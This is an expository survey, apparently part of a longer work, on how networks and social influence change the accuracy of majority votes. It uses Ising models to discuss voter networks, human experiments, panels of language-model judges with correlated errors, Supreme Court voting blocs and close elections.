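In most networks the official cannot work out how each conversation went. Conitzer gives an example with 16 voters, eight for each answer. The eight who vote for A form two separate cliques of four, in which everyone talks to everyone else. The eight who vote for B form a "wheel", a ring in which each person talks to both neighbours and the person opposite. Each group has 12 conversations, and every voter takes part in three.

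A simple count gives a tie. The official breaks it by comparing how easily each group could have been unanimously wrong. Each member of a wrong group could have had at most one conversation that favoured the truth, so no two such conversations can share a member. The table gives the number of ways to choose these conversations.

| Conversations favouring the truth | Ways in the two cliques | Ways in the wheel |
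|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 36 | 44 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |

If p is close to 1, conversations rarely go wrong, so the last row matters most. The cliques have more ways to be wrong with only eight misleading conversations, so they are more likely than the wheel to be mistaken. At p = 0.6, the row above matters more, and the wheel is more likely to be mistaken. The official must also consider how easily each group could have been unanimously right. This slightly favours the wheel but does not reverse either result, so the better answer is A at p = 0.6 and B at p = 0.9. Conitzer concludes that the network's shape alone cannot determine whose votes matter more.

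The effect is small in this example. Conitzer's probabilities imply that A has a 50.3% chance of being right at p = 0.6, and B a 52.2% chance at p = 0.9. Even as p approaches 1, B's chance rises only to 56%. Taking the network into account breaks a tie here, whereas it overturned a majority in the example with the four pairs.

Conitzer also proves that calculating the probability of the votes in this model is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems with no known fast method. The proof constructs networks in which the possible conversation results correspond to the ways of pairing everyone on one side of a second network with someone on the other side, and counting such pairings is known to be hard. This is a worst-case result, and the calculation can still be easy for small or simple networks.

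The official can quickly solve the related problem of finding the single most probable combination of a true answer and a full set of conversation results. But this can give a different answer from adding up the probabilities of all possible conversation results. With the cliques and the wheel, it finds a tie at every value of p because it doesn't count the number of ways a group can be wrong.

In large groups the official may not need to know the network. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, study a model in which each conversation gives a noisy estimate of how good each option is, and voters go by a weighted average of their conversations. With two options, their theorem implies that the accuracy of a simple majority tends to 1 on any network as the group grows, provided that voters with many conversations don't rely too heavily on any one of them.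 This happens because voters with few conversations have votes that are correlated with few others, while voters with many conversations are nearly always right. Each conversation affects at most two votes, so nothing in this model can mislead everybody at once, as a leader can.

### When the truth spreads more easily than error

People may find it easier to persuade a friend of something true than of something false. N would then depend on the true answer and no longer cancel out. Doucette, Hosseini and colleagues (2015), in *Voting with Social Networks*, call this "righteous argument". In addition to counting votes, they compare the number of links between two supporters of A with the number between two supporters of B. An answer wins if it leads on both counts, and a coin toss decides if the counts disagree.

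Counting these links gives extra weight to people with many neighbours. If we add up the neighbours of everyone who voted for A and subtract the same total for B, links between voters who disagree cancel, and each link between voters who agree counts twice. The official therefore treats the electorate like an Ising model in which a voter's field grows with the number of neighbours.

Doucette and colleagues tested the rule in simulated networks of 20 and 40 voters, at most half of whom started out right. Wrong voters were more likely to switch if many of their friends were right, while right voters switched at a low rate that did not depend on their friends. When influence was mutual and the amount of switching was intermediate, the rule was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than a simple count. When influence was one-way, the rule also counted links between opponents, and it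 did worse than a simple count in some settings.

These gains depend on the assumption that the truth spreads between friends and errors do not, so that right votes form clusters and wrong votes are scattered. If a false rumour spread between friends, wrong votes would cluster instead, and the same rule would favour the rumour. The official therefore has to know which answer spreads more easily, as well as who talks to whom.

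### Combining the verdicts of language models

Panels of language-model judges raise the same problem in practice. The judges usually don't see one another's verdicts, so a coupling between two of them describes a tendency to make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses one Ising model for the verdicts when the true answer is "yes" and another when it is "no".

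If the couplings are the same in both models, they cancel out as in Conitzer's argument. The best rule is then linear, meaning it weights each judge's verdict, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

The couplings can still affect the threshold if the voters lean towards one answer. Suppose 1,001 voters have a field of 0.04 towards "yes" when "yes" is true and no field when "no" is true. Without influence, the average lead for "yes" is 40 votes when "yes" is true and zero when "no" is true, so the official should choose "yes" if it leads by more than 20. With K = 0.75, the average leads are nearly 160 and zero, and the threshold rises to about 80. An official who doesn't know K could still learn the right threshold from past votes whose true answers are known.

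If the couplings depend on the true answer, agreement between judges is evidence in itself. With s = +1 for a verdict of "yes" and −1 for "no", the best rule becomes quadratic:

log-odds of "yes" = constant + Σ aᵢsᵢ + Σ (Jᵢⱼ(yes) − Jᵢⱼ(no)) sᵢsⱼ

The weight aᵢ is the difference between judge i's fields under the two answers, and the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. If two judges agree more often when the answer is "yes", their agreement supports "yes", even if both voted "no".

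Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring this can cause errors that persist however many judges there are. In a very large, fully mixed panel, for example, the judges might have K = 0.5 and a field of 0.25 towards "no" when the true answer is "no", so that 72% of them vote "no". When the true answer is "yes", they might have K = 1.5 and a field towards "yes" so weak that it affects only which side wins. About 93% of the judges then vote the same way, and they are right 85% of the time.

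Each judge is right 72% of the time when the answer is "no" and 80% of the time when it is "yes". A 93% vote for "no" happens only when the answer is "yes", but an official who treats the judges as independent will take it as overwhelming evidence for "no". The official therefore gets 15% of the "yes" questions wrong, however large the panel is. A rule that chooses "yes" whenever more than 85% of the judges vote the same way, whether for "yes" or "no", and chooses "no" otherwise, is almost always right.

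This panel is assumed to be above the critical point when one answer is true and below it when the other is, which is a strong assumption. The theorem shows what can go wrong, but we would need data to learn how much the couplings of real judges depend on the truth.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both rules on ten language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. The method learned the weights and couplings without seeing any true answers, by alternating between guessing the answers and refitting the weights and couplings to those guesses. The table gives the average accuracy over 20 trials.

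| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted majority, judges treated as independent | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising, same couplings for both answers | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, couplings that depend on the answer | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Most of the improvement over the weighted majority came from the linear Ising rule, which added seven to nine percentage points. Letting the couplings depend on the answer added about one more point on two tasks and nothing on the third. In summarisation, the couplings between judges were almost four times as strong overall for accurate summaries as for inaccurate ones, but using this difference did not improve accuracy.

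Couplings were mostly stronger between models from the same company. On toxicity, for example, they averaged 0.44 to 0.57 within companies and 0.30 across all other pairs. In summarisation, however, the coupling between the two DeepSeek models was slightly weaker than between models from different companies.

Kohli found much less room for improvement with the panel of nine judges described in the first section. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Across four datasets, the two main methods Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and equally good independent judges. But both methods treat the judges as independent, and Kohli did not test an Ising model. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. No rule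 is likely to close the whole gap, because correlated votes usually contain less evidence than independent ones.

Shared mistakes can also come from a hidden cause, such as judges' preference for long answers. *CARE* (2026) estimates such causes together with the quality of each answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that weak hidden causes produce nearly the same pattern of votes as an Ising model whose couplings do not depend on the truth. An Ising model that fits such votes well therefore doesn't show that the judges, or voters, influenced one another.

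### When should the network change the count?

An official should depart from a simple count if several votes may rest on the same evidence, if voters differ in how much evidence they have of their own, or if the true answer affects how people agree. The correction will change the decision only if it is larger than the margin. This is most likely in close votes, or when many votes come from very few sources.

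A correction based on a wrong model can also do harm. Hossain and colleagues compared ways of deciding which of a panel's majority verdicts to trust. When most judges made the same mistakes, discounting agreement between judges with correlated errors helped. When a small group of judges shared a weakness, counting the support from outside that group worked better. No fixed rule they tested was best in both cases, and the average correlation was a poor guide, since it could fall even as the majority became less reliable.

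They therefore let a program choose among the rules after seeing 100 examples whose answers people had checked. On eight new sets of factual claims, it chose the simple majority every time. If an official has no such examples and no good reason to assume a particular kind of influence, a simple count is a sensible default, but the official should not read its margin as if the votes were independent.

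## Does seeing others' votes help or harm human groups?

When everyone has a fixed signal and sees everyone else's vote, influence should in theory change how many people are right but not which answer wins. In several experiments that come close to this situation, people answer a factual question with two possible answers, see how others answered, and may then change their minds.

### Majorities grow, right or wrong

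In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) put online workers in 60 groups of 20. Each group answered one question, such as whether a jar held more or fewer than 350 sweets. Everyone answered once alone, then twice more after seeing all the others' latest answers, and earned money for being right. The researchers chose 15 questions, aiming for some that most people would get right, some that most would get wrong and some that would divide them evenly.

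The share of right answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in groups where the majority was right at the start, and fell by 6.3 points in groups where it was wrong.

| Majority at the start | Groups | Share of right answers rose | Fell | Stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Even split | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

None of the 33 right majorities shrank, so all were still right at the end. At least 22 of the 26 wrong majorities were still wrong. Majority accuracy was 55% before people saw one another's answers and between 55% and 62% afterwards. Individual accuracy rose by about two percentage points over all the groups, and would have risen more with easier questions. Three of the four groups that moved away from a wrong majority were estimating the market value of Coca-Cola, which people may have had time to look up.

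A pilot study helps explain these results. Becker and colleagues showed 450 people fictitious answers attributed to ten peers. When most of the peers disagreed with them, 30% of people changed their answer, compared with 7% when the peers were evenly split and 4% when most agreed. Suppose 12 people in a group of 20 are wrong and 8 are right, and 20% of the minority switch but 5% of the majority do. On average, 1.6 people switch from right to wrong and 0.6 switch from wrong to right, so the wrong majority grows to 13.

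People who were right were less likely to change their answers. In the main experiment, 13% of them did, compared with 21% of those who were wrong. But this difference is usually too small to keep a correct minority from shrinking. In the example, even if the people who are right were only half as likely to switch, their side would still lose 0.8 people and gain 0.6.

A chance lead can therefore look like a clear result. One group started with 53% for the wrong answer and finished with 74%. Even without this effect, a large majority is an unreliable guide, as *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) found in nine data sets. Even slim majorities were almost always right when people judged whether a tone or a light lasted longer than a standard. Experts predicting which of two players would do better in fantasy American football usually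 agreed strongly, but these large majorities were right only about 60% of the time.

Other experiments find that the benefit of influence depends on people's initial opinions. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2018) had groups decide by majority vote and told some voters which choices were popular. This helped when a minority of voters were biased towards the wrong answer and did harm when a majority were. In *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments*, a 2024 experiment, people were right 69% of the time alone and 73% of the time with social information. Their accuracy was 84% when that information was right and 47% when it was wrong. These averages imply that the information was right about 70% of the time, hardly more often than participants were right alone.

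### People who are not sure

In the Ising model, every voter must choose a side. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, let people say they were not sure. In four sessions, 52 students answered five questions ten times each, seeing how many of their contacts had given each answer. A right answer earned 10 tokens, "not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned nothing. In two sessions everyone saw everyone else. In the other two, some links ran only one way and the students changed places before each question.

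| Question | Right at first | Wrong at first | Right after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets | 41% | 35% | 60% |
| Which cards to turn over to test a rule | 25% | 46% | 27% |
| The name of a film character | 37% | 8% | 78% |
| Whether only the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 41% | 27% | 59% |
| Whether a picture has more black or white dots | 25% | 16% | 82% |

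The right answer's share rose by 18 to 57 percentage points on the four questions where it led at first. It rose by only two points on the card puzzle, where the wrong answer led at first. The result for the dots is a special case because the students knew that the researchers had told somebody the right answer.

About half of the students who started out unsure ended up right, compared with a quarter of those who started out wrong. Questions that many people confidently got wrong were therefore riskier for the group than questions that many people could not answer. The experiment had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without seeing other answers, so part of the improvement may have come from having longer to think.

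On the widgets question, whichever answer led at the start of a session also won that session. Girard and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, who asked the same question but had people type an exact number. At first, the most common wrong answer was several times as popular as the right one, but the right answer quickly took over in three of the four connected networks. An exact number may be easier to check than a choice between "at least 50 minutes" and "less than 50 minutes". If people can recognise the right answer once they see it, a minority who have it can win, because seeing it gives the others new evidence.

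### Sharing estimates instead of votes

Many yes-or-no questions depend on a number. Suppose five colleagues must decide whether to build software or buy it for $100,000. Building it would really cost $90,000, so they should vote to build. They compare their estimates of that cost, and three move towards the average.

| | Estimated cost of building, in thousands of dollars | Average | Votes to build |
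|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80, 95, 110, 120, 195 | 120 | 2 |
| After | 85, 105, 110, 120, 150 | 114 | 1 |

The average is now closer to the truth because the person with the worst estimate moved furthest. But that person's estimate started far above $100,000 and is still above it, so their vote did not change. Only the second colleague's vote changed, because their estimate crossed $100,000 in the wrong direction.

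Becker and colleagues give a general rule for groups that eventually agree on one number. The initial majority grows unless the cut-off lies between the group's original median and the number that everyone settles on. This is because the initial majority is on the same side of the cut-off as the median, and everyone ends up on the same side as the final number. The rule does not depend on the true cost. Suppose the five colleagues all settle on $114,000. If buying costs $100,000, the wrong majority becomes unanimous. If buying costs $112,000, three of the five correctly vote to build at first, but all five end up voting to buy.

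To test the rule, Becker and colleagues took estimates from three earlier experiments and worked out how people would have voted for many possible cut-offs. The rule predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in 76% to 84% of cases, depending on the experiment. The average estimate became more accurate in 55% to 72% of the trials.

In one of these experiments, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to positions in networks of 40. One group estimated the calories in a meal that had 729. After seeing other estimates, the group raised its average from 435 to 466. If the question had been whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, the share of people answering wrongly would have grown from 74% to 84%. Nobody cast these votes, though, and people might revise their views differently if they knew they were going to vote.

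Becker and colleagues advise groups to vote independently if they must vote, and otherwise to discuss and average their estimates. Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021) tested a similar idea in *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, with 900 people in 45 groups of 20. Each group judged two true and two false news items. In 15 groups, people saw what share of the others thought an item was true, and in the other 30 they saw the average probability the others gave that it was true.

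Groups that started wrong were more likely to end up right if they shared probabilities than if they shared votes. On an item about terrorism, the difference was more than 50 percentage points, and none of the groups that shared votes corrected themselves. However, the experiment changed both what groups shared and how they decided. Groups that shared votes decided by majority, while groups that shared probabilities decided by whether their average was above 50%. The comparison also leaves out groups that started right and became wrong, so it does not measure the total effect on accuracy.

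### When could influence improve a vote?

Christian Ganser and Marc Keuschnigg reached a more favourable conclusion in *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* (2018). In their computer simulations, social influence helped groups combine information and made their votes more accurate.

This can happen because a simple count gives every vote the same weight, however strong the voter's evidence is. Suppose one juror has strong evidence for the right answer, scored as +3, and two have weak evidence for the wrong one, scored as −1 each. If they vote independently, the wrong answer wins two votes to one. If they first tell one another how strong their evidence is and adopt the average, +1/3, all three vote for the right answer. Becker and colleagues' rule covers this case too, since the cut-off of zero lies between the median of −1 and the final opinion of +1/3.

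Whether influence improves the vote therefore depends on what people share and who persuades whom. Sharing how strongly they hold their opinions helps if people with strong opinions tend to have strong evidence. If those people are merely overconfident, it can turn a right majority into a wrong one. In Becker and colleagues' main experiment, people could share only their votes, not the strength of their opinions. Influence can also help on average in a simulation simply because the agents start out right more often than wrong, so most of the majorities that grow are right.

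People sometimes give the better judge more influence. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* (2016), pairs made better joint decisions when the partners could influence each other, because the more reliable partner came to dominate. When they couldn't, they gave too much weight to the less reliable partner's judgment. But a group cannot count on this, since Becker and colleagues note that on many yes-or-no questions the more confident people are more often wrong.

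### A model with two possible outcomes

In 2025, Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, tried to explain several of these results with one model. Let I be the chance that a person answers correctly alone, x the share of other people who are right, and w the weight that the person gives to their answers. The chance of a right answer is

(1 − w)I + wS(x), where S(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

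S is an S-curve that exaggerates the majority. If 75% of the others are right, S is 0.9.

A large group in which everyone revises at the same time settles where this chance equals x. If w is small, this happens at only one value of x. If w is large enough, there are two stable values, one with most people right and one with most people wrong, and the outcome depends on how the group starts. This change from one stable value to two is called a bifurcation. If people alone would be right half the time, it happens at w = 0.5. If 70% of people would be right alone, a wrong majority can last only if w is above about 0.73.

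The bifurcation closely resembles the critical point of the Ising model. If we write the equation in terms of the magnetisation m, which is 2x − 1, it becomes

m = (1 − w)(2I − 1) + w × 2m / (1 + m²)

while the Ising mean-field equation is m = tanh(Km + h). When m and h are small, both reduce to m = Km + h, with K = 2w and h = (1 − w)(2I − 1), so w = 0.5 corresponds to the critical coupling K = 1. The table compares the two rules for people who would be right 60% of the time alone.

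| Share of others who are right | Chance of a right answer, Yang and Grenier's rule with w = 0.75 | Chance of a right answer, Ising rule with K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The curves differ by at most eight percentage points, but the models differ on when a wrong majority can last. At these settings, it can last in the Ising model only if people would be right less than about 60% of the time alone, compared with about 74% under Yang and Grenier's rule. Yang and Grenier's voters give their own judgement less weight as they give others more, whereas Ising voters give their own evidence full weight however strong the coupling is.

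Yang and Grenier compared their model with four published experiments, using questions that 40% to 60% of people answered correctly alone. In three of the experiments, including the quizzes by Mori and colleagues, people answered in turn. In all three, the distribution of the share of right answers had two peaks with influence, as already described for the quizzes, and one peak without it.

The fourth was Becker and colleagues' experiment, the only one in which people revised their votes together. One peak fitted its data slightly better than two, by a standard measure that penalises complexity. Yang and Grenier attribute this to the small number of revisions. With w = 0.75, their simulated groups also have one peak after two rounds, but two peaks after 100.

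Yang and Grenier also use the model to explain an apparent conflict between two findings. Frey and van de Rijt found in 2021 that answering in turn raised individual accuracy but lowered majority accuracy on questions that most people got right, whereas Becker and colleagues found that correct majorities grew. In Yang and Grenier's simulations of such questions, moderate influence lowers majority accuracy when people answer in turn, because an early mistake can mislead everyone who answers later. It raises majority accuracy when people revise their answers together.

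But the two experiments do not really conflict. The majority was already right, so its growth raised only the accuracy of individuals. The simulated gain in majority accuracy also depends on people in the model forming their own judgement afresh in every round, with new random noise.

### What can the data distinguish?

The experiments provide better evidence about how people switch than about the exact shape of the curve. Under both rules in the table, a person's previous vote has no effect on the next one. If people answer a question as if by coin toss, half of those who see an evenly split group should therefore change their answer on the next vote. In Becker and colleagues' pilot, only 7% did, which fits fixed signals much better than noise that is redrawn for each vote.

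The shape of the curve is harder to determine. *Dynamical-System Model Predicts* (2021), a forerunner of Yang and Grenier's model, notes that the shape of the response to the majority varies among human groups. In *Playing nice*, a 2013 memory experiment, the accuracy of people's second answers rose linearly with the number of group members who appeared to be right. The shape matters because a linear response produces no bifurcation.

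Two peaks in the distribution of votes do not prove that there is one either. If S were a straight line, Yang and Grenier's model of people answering in turn would have the same distribution as a copying group with committed voters, which can have two peaks if the committed voters have little influence. Differences between questions can also produce two peaks. If 42% of people get one question right and 58% get another right, the majority in most groups will tend to be wrong on the first and right on the second.

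The pilot also cannot show which side of the critical point people are on. When most of the ten peers were on one side, 30% of the people who disagreed with that majority switched to its side, and 4% of those who agreed with it left. If people kept switching at these rates, they would eventually agree with the majority 88% of the time. The majority in these cases averaged 75%, and an Ising voter would agree with a majority of that size equally often if K were about 2, well above the critical point.

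Suppose instead that everyone who resisted has made up their mind for good. If people were evenly divided at first and then saw a 75% majority, 48% of them would stay on its side and 15% would join it, for a total of 63%. This is less than 75%, so the majority could not sustain itself. The same data therefore put the group above the critical point if people keep reconsidering and below it if they reconsider only once.

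### New evidence and different networks

People may gain more from one another when new evidence keeps arriving. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had 606 people guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. After each of 20 guesses, each person saw their own newly drawn ball, whose colour matched the urn 60% of the time. An on-screen table recorded everything they had seen. Someone who made perfect use of their own 19 balls would get the last guess right 81% of the time, rising to more than 99% if they saw the balls of all eight group members.

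People who saw their own balls and the others' earlier guesses did significantly better than people who saw only their own balls. Seeing the guesses still helped when everyone could already see all the balls, even though the guesses then added no evidence. People relied on the guesses mostly when the numbers of red and green balls were close. They may have benefited from other people's work in interpreting the evidence.

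Agranov and colleagues reproduce their main results with a model in which people respond, with some randomness, to a weighted sum of the signals and the others' guesses. An Ising voter responds to field and coupling in the same way, except that here the evidence accumulates. However, the results concern individual accuracy, and the benefit may depend on group size. Agranov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with pairs that found no significant difference.

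When people saw only their own balls and the others' guesses, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Majority accuracy could still improve with size. *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (Bate, Pilgrim and Mann, 2026) models people who gather evidence at the same time and each decide once they are confident enough. In this model, individual accuracy is highest at a particular group size, while majority accuracy keeps rising as the group grows.

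Experiments that vary who sees whom show that the network matters and that people do not follow the theory's simple rules. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) gave each person one private signal and let them guess repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' guesses. Some networks could not combine the signals even if everyone behaved optimally. People also reacted too little to new information and did not imitate better-informed neighbours enough. When people guess only once and in turn, dense networks can be less accurate than sparse ones. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) found this by comparing 130 networks of each kind.

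### Looking for a critical point

These experiments support two predictions, that majorities tend to grow and that the effect on individual accuracy depends on which side starts ahead. They do not test whether a critical point exists. Testing that would require putting the same question to many groups while varying how strongly people influence one another, then repeating the experiment with larger groups. Suppose people would be equally likely to choose either answer on their own. As groups grow, their vote shares should cluster more closely around one half if influence is below the critical point, and around two separate values if it is above.

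These experiments also don't test the prediction that a large group can hold a wrong majority for an extremely long time before correcting itself. Becker and colleagues allowed two revisions, and Girard and colleagues allowed nine. A wrong majority that lasts this long may be in an Ising trap, which chance will eventually break, or its members may have stopped reconsidering. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to run until some wrong majorities collapsed, then check whether the average time to collapse grows exponentially with group size.

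## Do real votes fit an Ising model?

Elections, courts and surveys supply far more votes than any experiment, and researchers have fitted the Ising model and related models to many of them. Fitting means finding the field h and coupling J that make the recorded votes most probable, or that best reproduce chosen features of them. A good fit shows that the model can describe the votes, but not that voters influenced one another or that the majority was right.

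### Estimating field and coupling

The easiest data to use record each vote and the neighbours' votes just before it. Let S again be the number of neighbours at +1 minus the number at −1. For Glauber voters, a plot of the observed log-odds of a +1 vote against S should be a straight line with slope 2J and height 2h at S = 0. Suppose people with two neighbours on each side vote +1 60% of the time, and people with all four neighbours at +1 do so 88% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.4 for the first group and 2.0 for the second, so h and J are both about 0.2. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

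Courts record only final votes, but the same few members vote many times. We can therefore adjust the fields and couplings until the model reproduces each member's average vote and the correlation between each pair of members' votes. A national election gives us only one pattern of votes and no record of who talks to whom. Fitting a model to it requires further assumptions, such as that every county is a separate group following the same rule.

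Most of the votes in these datasets have no known right answer. In a typical fit, +1 stands for "yes", "affirm" or "Leave", and the field measures a lean towards that answer, whether or not it is right. If a fitted group's majority chooses +1 in 90% of votes, it is right 90% of the time if +1 is always right and 10% of the time if +1 is always wrong. Even a perfect fit is therefore little evidence of how accurate majorities are.

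### Influence or similarity?

Friends often vote alike. One may have persuaded the other, both may have relied on the same source, or they may have become friends because they already agreed, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. Suppose two friends vote the same way 60% of the time and each answer gets half of all votes. Each of these explanations can account for that:

| Explanation | What would produce 60% agreement |
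|---|---|
| Influence | An Ising coupling of J = 0.203 between the friends |
| A shared source | Both read the same one of two rival newspapers, and each votes with it 72% of the time |
| Choice of friends | One person in five picks a friend who already agrees, and the others pick at random |

In every row, both friends vote +1 in 30% of cases, both vote −1 in 30%, and they disagree in 40%, so no statistical method can tell the rows apart using these votes alone.

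The same ambiguity affects entire groups. In a fully mixed Ising group of n voters with total coupling K, influence multiplies the probability of a margin M by exp(KM²/(2n)). This factor equals the average of exp(xM) when x is drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance K/n, and exp(xM) is the factor that an extra field x would contribute. The votes therefore have the same distribution as those of voters who ignore one another but share a field that varies at random from question to question.

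The earlier group of 1,001 voters, with h = 0.02 and K = 0.75, had a majority that was right 90% of the time. Independent voters would produce almost the same votes if their individual accuracy averaged 54% and varied between questions with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. But a secret ballot would lower majority accuracy to 74% in the earlier group and change nothing for the independent voters.

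With records over time, we can check whether people switch after their friends do. But a news story can reach one friend before the other, and people can drop friends who disagree with them. The safest way to measure influence is to choose at random what people see, as Becker and colleagues did when they showed people fictitious answers.

### Voting blocs on the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court is convenient to model because it is small and its nine justices vote together on many cases. In *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court* (2013), Lee, Broedersz and Bialek studied the court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist. They looked for the maximum entropy distribution, which is the probability distribution that matches the correlation between every pair of justices while assuming as little else as possible. It has the form of an Ising model and describes 512 possible voting patterns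 with 36 couplings, one for each pair, and at most nine fields.

If the justices had voted independently, about 1% of decisions would have been unanimous and 5–4 splits would have been the most common result. Real decisions were unanimous far more often, and the pairwise model closely reproduces that frequency. It also reproduces how strongly each justice's vote was related to the majority's decision, although the fit used no information about groups of three or more.

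Every correlation between two justices was positive, but some of the fitted couplings were negative, especially between justices at opposite ends of the political spectrum. This can happen when two opponents both tend to agree with colleagues in the middle. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each have a coupling of 0.8 with a moderate and a coupling of −0.2 with each other. Without fields, they still agree 63% of the time. On the real court, a positive vote by Clarence Thomas, the most conservative justice, raised the chance of a positive vote by John Paul Stevens, the most liberal, by about four percentage points. That figure includes all indirect effects through their colleagues.

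The couplings thus give a compact description of the court's voting blocs, but they may not measure persuasion. When the law is clear, nine justices who never spoke to one another would still agree. A model that uses the same fields for every case has to represent this agreement as positive coupling. The same caution applies to *Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* (2017), which extends the method to a much longer period, including justices who never served together. Of 248 correlations between justices who did serve together, only two were negative, those of William O. Douglas with Chief Justice Warren Burger and with Rehnquist.

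### Why are so many elections close?

Large elections pose the opposite puzzle, because the result is often close even though large regions vote alike. In 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and in 2020 Andrzej Duda won the Polish presidency with 51.0%. An Ising model without a field can produce an even split if the coupling is weak, but then the two sides are scattered almost at random. If the coupling is strong, neighbours agree but one side wins by a landslide.

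Devauchelle, Szymczak and Nowakowski (2024), in *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections*, proposed that voters follow their friends but react against opinion polls. They added a term to the Ising energy that is proportional to the square of the average vote, so lopsided results have a high energy. This is the same as giving every pair of voters in the country a tiny negative coupling.

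The first simulations had 94 voters on a flat network of triangles. With a lot of noise, the vote was close to even, and neighbours agreed only half the time. With little noise and no polls, the group became unanimous. Adding the polls split the voters into two camps of nearly equal size, and about 90% of neighbours agreed.

The size of the electorate matters because a split electorate has a boundary between the two camps, where neighbours disagree. Quadrupling the number of voters only doubles the length of this boundary but quadruples the energy saved by avoiding a landslide. Small electorates should therefore be nearly unanimous and large ones evenly split. In 168 two-way elections from 31 countries since 1990, countries with fewer than about a million voters did tend to have large margins, and larger countries typically had margins of about seven percentage points. From the change at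 a million voters, Devauchelle and colleagues estimate that a poll affects the average voter about 200 times less than friends and neighbours do.

Another estimate by Devauchelle and colleagues fits the explanation less well. Fluctuations in the Polish polls imply a coupling of about 0.07, a quarter of the critical value for this network (0.27). They describe this as near the critical point and suggest that electorates may adjust themselves to that point. But the coupling is below the critical value, where noise should prevent two separate camps from forming, and the formula behind the estimate assumes that the camps exist. They call these numbers preliminary because they rest on a small data set and on crude assumptions, such as identical voters.

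Other mechanisms could produce the same results. Parties may change their programmes until each appeals to about half of the voters, or people in different regions may want different things. Araújo, Andrade and Herrmann (2010), in *Tactical Voting in Plurality Elections*, attributed small margins to tactical voters who use polls to decide which candidate to support. They reproduced the distribution of votes in Brazilian mayoral elections with two, three and four candidates. But tactical voting cannot explain close contests between only two options, because voters in those contests have no reason to abandon their favourite.

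The Polish map shows how hard it is to choose between such explanations. In 2020, the boundary between the two camps followed the border of nineteenth-century Prussia. Devauchelle and colleagues speculate that fewer friendships and marriages cross the old border, which would make it a natural place for a boundary in their model. This explanation relies on coupling. The usual explanation is that the two sides have different cultures and political traditions, which corresponds to a field that varies from place to place.

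If a question with a true answer produced such close results, its majority could still be accurate. In this model, the Polish vote share fluctuates by only about half a percentage point. If the field pointed towards the truth and the average result was 51%, the majority would be correct in about 98% of votes.

### Counties and census data

The committed-voter model predicts how much results differ from county to county. Braha and de Aguiar (2017), in *Voting contagion*, fitted it to county results from almost a century of US presidential elections. They report that the model fits the distribution of vote shares very well, and that social contagion became abruptly stronger during the period.

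The estimate of contagion comes from the spread of results across counties. In a large county with a₁ committed voters for one party and a₂ for the other, the first party's vote share has mean p = a₁/(a₁ + a₂) and variance p(1 − p)/(a₁ + a₂ + 1). If county results average 50%, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives a fit of 24 committed voters per county, and one of 15 points gives about 10. With fewer committed voters, people mostly copy one another, so a wider spread counts as more contagion.

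But county results would also spread out if Democrats and Republicans moved to different counties, even if nobody influenced anyone. If the average lean varied between counties in the same way as the shared mood described earlier, the vote counts would have the same distribution as under copying. The excellent fit is therefore evidence for the shape of the distribution, but not for any particular cause.

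In *Inference and Influence of Large-Scale Social Networks Using Snapshot Population Behaviour*, Godoy-Lorite and Jones (2020) used census data to try to separate influence from similarity. They applied their method to the 2016 referendum on EU membership and two London mayoral elections. Each person in their model has a position in a "social space" whose dimensions include age, income and place of residence. These characteristics affect the vote directly through the field, and also affect who knows whom, because people close together in this space are more likely to be linked. In one illustration, two people in the same position are linked with probability 0.5. The probability falls to 0.27 if they differ by 0.1 on one dimension and to less than 0.01 if they differ by 0.5.

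To fit the model, Godoy-Lorite and Jones repeatedly guessed its parameters, generated a random network, ran Glauber dynamics on it and compared the simulated results with the real ones, area by area. They kept only the guesses that produced results close to the real ones. The fitted models could predict voting results left out of the fitting, and the estimates of homophily agreed with earlier research. They also used the models to estimate how lower income inequality or more friendships between unlike people might have reduced polarisation.

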